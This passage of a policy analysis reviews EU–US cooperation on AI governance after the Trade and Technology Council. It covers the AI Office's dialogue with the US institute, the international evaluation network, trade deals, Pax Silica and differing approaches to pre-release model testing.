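In April 2024 part of the task passed to two new bodies, the European AI Office, which is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and the US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST. Their leaders, who had already briefed each other on their mandates, promised a dialogue to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. Ministers expected the dialogue to help carry out the roadmap. Margrethe Vestager, one of the EU's co-chairs, said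 it would also cover "how to understand and interpret regulatory approaches in both jurisdictions", according to the news agency Trend.

The dialogue opened in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three main topics: watermarking and other ways to authenticate AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the public good (in practice, weather modelling). The two bodies' directors, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, led the discussion. Scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also took part.

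The two institutes said they were both interested in exploring and promoting good watermarking tools and in exchanging more research on the risks of synthetic content. They also repeated their ambition to build an international network of similar bodies. They did not announce a common benchmark, a plan to test a model together or a way to use each other's results. The outcome was modest even for a first meeting, and one of the topics, weather modelling, had little to do with evaluating risk. Neither side appears to have announced a second session.

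The joint work continued in the larger network, which nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco, NIST announced the findings of a first multilateral testing exercise. The European Commission described the exercise as a prototype that might eventually lead to "complementary testing among network members", and its AI Office coordinated a joint statement on risk assessment with the UK. The network's work came closer to the roadmap's idea of joint evaluations than anything the council had produced. The council deserves only part of the credit, since the plan for a network also came out of the AI summit in Seoul that year.

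### After the American institute changed its name

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would continue testing but focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick did not name the EU, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate for such regulation. In the roadmap, the EU and US had promised to lead jointly in international standards bodies.

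The EU and US had already lost some of their common ground on bias, one of the roadmap's first three subjects for cooperation on standards. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The change did not affect all of NIST's work, since its collection of metrics still has entries on fairness.

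The US stayed in the international network. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK is its coordinator. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, along with unresolved questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's work and that CAISI takes part to advance American interests.

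A longer guidance document for outside evaluators followed at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It explains how to choose a benchmark, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and make results comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance as building most notably on a NIST publication.

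Comparability matters because small choices in testing can change a score greatly. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent try. An evaluator who allows one try will record a success rate of 20%, while one who allows ten and counts the task as solved if any try succeeds will record 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If an American and a European institute made these different choices, they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

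The network's guidance addresses this problem, and both the EU and the US belong to the group that agreed on it, which is progress on one of the roadmap's aims. But the guidance isn't binding, and it covers advanced AI models, whereas the roadmap covered AI systems in general and the settings in which people use them. The guidance would do little for the Ohio company, whose customers care whether its software treats applicants fairly.

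Each side also has its own arrangements for testing the most advanced models. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release. The AI Office has had legal powers since 2 August 2026. Maria Federica Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She argues that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these choices as decisions.

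The two bodies could therefore test the same model separately, and no public agreement commits either to share its results or accept the other's. The European side still has some interest in closer work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had called for more cooperation among national AI safety organisations. She also promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, while acknowledging that Washington opposes international regulation.

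## How the council's AI work was judged, and what outlasted it

Most published assessments of the TTC cover all ten working groups and generally rank AI among its more successful areas. Several came out early, when there was little to judge except plans.

### Why AI suited the council

Burwell and Rodríguez (2023), in *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describe a dilemma for the TTC. It worked best on subjects where neither side had to change its own rules, but the businesses and other stakeholders whose support it needed wanted it to tackle those rules.

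They contrast AI with the EU's laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which the European Commission had proposed before the council started. American officials tried to use the council to dissuade the EU from pursuing these laws, but it was too late, and governments rarely weaken their own rules under foreign pressure. Cooperating on AI was easier because few rules existed yet. The two sides also broadly agreed on how people should use the technology, and both worried about China.

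But AI was only partly a new field. The EU's member states adopted their position on the AI Act in December 2022, the same month as the roadmap. Burwell and Rodríguez warned that the roadmap might have come too late, and that in practice the Act would define "risk". They were right about "risk", which the council's glossary never defined.

Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, reached a similar view less than two months after the roadmap came out. She argued that the council's non-binding form made negotiation quicker but limited what its decisions could achieve. She thought AI benefited because ministers mostly kept their worst disputes, such as American subsidies for electric cars, off the agenda. The European commissioner Thierry Breton stayed away from the December 2022 meeting for that reason. Jeanmaire also criticised the process as opaque. But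 she was generous about the results, writing that the roadmap had "launched" a shared repository of metrics when the two sides had only promised one.

Both arguments explain why the council didn't bring the AI Act and American policy closer together, but not why its experts never published a survey of standards or a collection of metrics, neither of which would have needed a treaty or a change in the law. The way the council worked better explains their absence.

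### Few results for business

Brattberg (2024) reviews all six ministerial meetings in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. He praises the AI roadmap, the shared definitions and the contacts between the two sides' new AI offices. He finds the council's overall record mixed and writes that the council "mostly failed to produce any groundbreaking results".

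He gives two reasons that apply to AI. Ministers met about every six months, which pressured the working groups to announce something each time, even on subjects that needed years of work. Companies also had few chances to contribute, although they hold much of the expertise on AI. Many firms and civil society groups gradually lost interest. The first reason fits the roadmap well, because experts can finish a list of definitions between two meetings, but a risk tracker needs people to add incidents for years.

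Micol Bertolini judged the council more harshly after the April 2024 meeting. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, she wrote that the meeting had brought no concrete commercial benefits, although roadmaps and principles might help in the long term. The organisers let stakeholders watch a public conversation between the leaders but held no workshop, roundtable or formal consultation. The AI experts did consult the public on their glossary, though only for four weeks. Bertolini works for the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, a business lobby, so she naturally measures the council by what companies gained. But she seems right about the lack of commercial benefits, because the Ohio company with the hiring software would still have had to pay for everything the AI Act requires, even with the glossary to read.

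For *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, a report published in January 2024, Echikson and Lilkov interviewed officials, analysts and business representatives and found two schools of thought. "Minimalists" thought the council succeeded simply by keeping the two sides talking, and weren't bothered by its short list of achievements, while "maximalists" thought it failed because it avoided the disputes that mattered. Echikson and Lilkov themselves call the concrete outputs minimal and name a common standard for charging electric vehicles as one of the few real deals.

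There is less need to choose between these schools when judging the AI work, because the EU and the US wrote down what they intended to do. The council finished the glossary but published none of the other main tools, which falls short of the plan whether or not one expected it to settle the dispute over green subsidies. The minimalist defence, which works for a forum that promised only to talk, is weaker for a roadmap with a list of tasks.

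### Trust, and the response to Russia

The best argument for the council is that it rebuilt working relationships. Brattberg describes transatlantic relations at the end of the first Trump administration as badly damaged. Regular meetings then gave ministers and officials time to get to know one another, and he thinks these ties helped them manage the quarrel over the Inflation Reduction Act. This is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody can know how the quarrel would have gone without the council.

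The strongest example is the response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five months after the first ministerial meeting. The council already had a working group on export controls, and the EU and the US quickly agreed on unprecedented controls on technology exports to Russia. Echikson and Lilkov credit the council with bringing the right people together.

The TTC didn't make the decisions, however. An American president can impose export controls quickly and alone, while in the EU, as Jeanmaire points out, the member states negotiated and decided on the measures in the Foreign Affairs Council. The TTC probably made coordination faster, but the two sides would most likely have imposed sanctions without it.

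It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI. In early 2022 both governments wanted roughly the same measures, and the war forced them to act within days. The AI experts had no deadline, and their governments disagreed on whether to have binding rules.

### Did the council start the G7's Hiroshima process?

Brattberg credits the council with a major influence on AI policy, writing that a voluntary EU–US code of conduct for AI "laid the foundation" for the Hiroshima AI process, in which the G7 countries and the EU discussed generative AI.

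This can't be right as stated, because the Hiroshima process came first. G7 leaders called for it in their summit communiqué of 20 May 2023. The council's fourth ministerial meeting, where Margrethe Vestager announced the plan for a code, took place in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May, according to the joint statement on the U.S. Department of Commerce's website. The code was still only an idea, and Vestager promised a draft within weeks. In the joint statement, the ministers wrote that their work on generative AI would complement the Hiroshima process.

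The council's draft may still have contributed to the G7's voluntary code of conduct, which was published on 30 October 2023, five months after Luleå. The EU and the US took part in both efforts, so their officials could easily have brought text from one to the other. In January 2024 the European account of the council's fifth meeting mentioned only the G7 code, which suggests that the transatlantic draft had been a step towards that code or that the G7 had made the draft unnecessary.

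Given the dates, the EU–US code can't have started the Hiroshima process, but it may have influenced the G7's code. Only the drafts could settle that, and the EU and US don't seem to have published a draft of their code. Similar wording in a final text would be weak evidence, because the voluntary commitments that leading American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered some of the same ground, including testing before release.

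### After April 2024

The council seems not to have met at ministerial level after Leuven in April 2024. In assessments from that year, Brattberg saw a serious risk that a second Trump administration would abandon the council as a relic of the Biden years, and Echikson and Lilkov proposed a permanent secretariat to protect it. Bertolini wrote for CEPA that the leaders in Leuven avoided discussing structural reforms.

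Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration doesn't appear to have formally abolished the council, and most likely just stopped using it. The US trade representative's copy of the last joint statement is now on an archived website, but new administrations routinely archive their predecessors' pages. The European Commission's page on the council has the dates 2021–2024 in its title.

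The non-binding design probably made this easier, since neither side had to withdraw from anything. Burwell and Rodríguez had argued in 2023 that business support would be crucial if political support fell after the American election. By 2024 the council had given companies few reasons to defend it. Even enthusiastic companies, though, probably could not have saved it from an administration preparing tariffs against Europe.

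Brattberg also predicted that some technical cooperation could continue without political direction, especially on digital issues. That has happened to a limited extent. The dialogue between the European AI Office and its American counterpart seems to have stopped after one session, but both sides still work on evaluation methods in the international network of AI institutes.

### Trade texts that leave AI rules alone

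The main economic agreement between the EU and the US since then is about tariffs. They reached it at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025 and set out the details in a joint statement that August. On AI, the statement is mainly about hardware. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase that could cover many European laws, but the statement does not mention the AI Act. The two sides said they intended to recognise each other's standards for cars, but the statement has no similar provision for AI.

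The European Parliament approved the deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, notes that the vote left open whether the EU's two laws on online platforms would survive American trade pressure. Later that month the member states adopted two regulations that implement the deal's tariff commitments, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The negotiations therefore left the AI Act intact, and the two sides made no progress towards getting their AI rules to work together.

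### The American offer of an AI partnership

In June 2026 the two sides had a more urgent problem, because American authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, and Europeans were among those who lost access. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). The day before, *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that the two sides had discussed an arrangement for "trusted partners" to use advanced models. The 2022 roadmap did not cover access to models. It rested on the assumption that Europeans could buy American AI, and dealt with how to measure whether that AI was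 trustworthy.

About a week later, news broke that the US had offered the EU an AI partnership. The fullest account is by 李, in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, based on American press reports. The draft was one page long and covered three areas:

- regulation that favours innovation
- joint research and exports of AI technology
- investment in both directions

EU ambassadors heard a briefing on it that week, and some member states worried that the US would use the partnership to promote its own AI products.

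The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has almost the same wording as the reported draft. Its unnamed signatories support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, software and models that AI depends on. The statement doesn't define a pro-innovation rule or include plans for shared terms, standards or tests.

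Such a text would probably change little for a regulator. A European official could cite it to argue that the AI Act promotes innovation by making people trust AI, and an American official could cite the same sentence against the Act. The council's roadmap was no more binding, but it gave experts specific work to do. It is unclear whether the EU accepted the offer.

### European objections to a wider pact

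The EU did join a different American initiative, Pax Silica. The US State Department leads this alliance to secure the supply of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips. MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026) reports that the EU signed up to the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June after months of internal deliberation. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the Commission's confirmation that the declaration is a political statement and isn't legally binding. It also relays a Euronews report that France was among the most vocal sceptics.

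Membership soon seemed to come with conditions. In August, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.

The US wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact and planned to have members endorse it in San Francisco on 15 November. On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries found definitions vague, disagreed with the US over the term "superintelligence" and saw risks to their regulatory autonomy.

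The TTC had been designed to avoid this last objection, and its experts had left contested terms undefined for the same reason. That caution limited what the council achieved, but the reaction to Pax Silica suggests that it may also have been necessary to get European governments to take part.

### Closer positions, less trust

Scott (2026) writes in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Brussels and Washington are nevertheless gradually converging on subjects from AI governance to children's safety online, even as they trust each other less. He calls the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 a turning point for European officials, because the island belongs to Denmark, an ally. In his view, cooperation on shared priorities has become politically impossible, although many policymakers privately admit that they still agree on a lot.

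Scott ran workshops on digital policy for the Atlantic Council, so he has heard officials speak frankly. But his article gives an observer's judgement of trust rather than a measurement. His most specific examples of convergence also come from outside AI. Meta's settlement over social media in California resembles findings by the European Commission, and competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have won cases over Google's app store.

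Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), a report from a G20 meeting in September, offers better evidence on AI. In it, Henna Virkkunen said that Americans often arrive at "very similar things anyway", through court cases and state laws. The Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which may give officials access for up to 30 days. The EU is working on its own framework for testing before release. Virkkunen has an interest in presenting the European approach as normal, and the Trump administration used the same meeting to urge other countries to avoid it. Still, both governments now want to examine powerful models before release, which was not a focus of the AI Act's original proposal or the roadmap.

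The EU and the US disagree about whether oversight of AI should be compulsory. Later in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) reports that an American pact with the industry, made about a week later, leaves companies to supervise themselves. The White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for reviewing models, so European regulators will find it hard to tell whether an American review measures what they want measured. The roadmap's joint tests were meant to solve this problem.

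The EU and the US share more concerns about AI than they did while the council was meeting, but they trust each other less. Recognizing each other's tests depends on both similar rules and trust, so it looks no closer.

The EU has meanwhile looked for other partners. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU's AI cooperation with twelve of them and concludes that Europe is more sought after than its reputation for lagging behind suggests. India has had its own Trade and Technology Council with the EU since 2023. In July 2026 the two planned a joint AI roadmap in that council, roughly the stage the EU and the US were at in May 2022.
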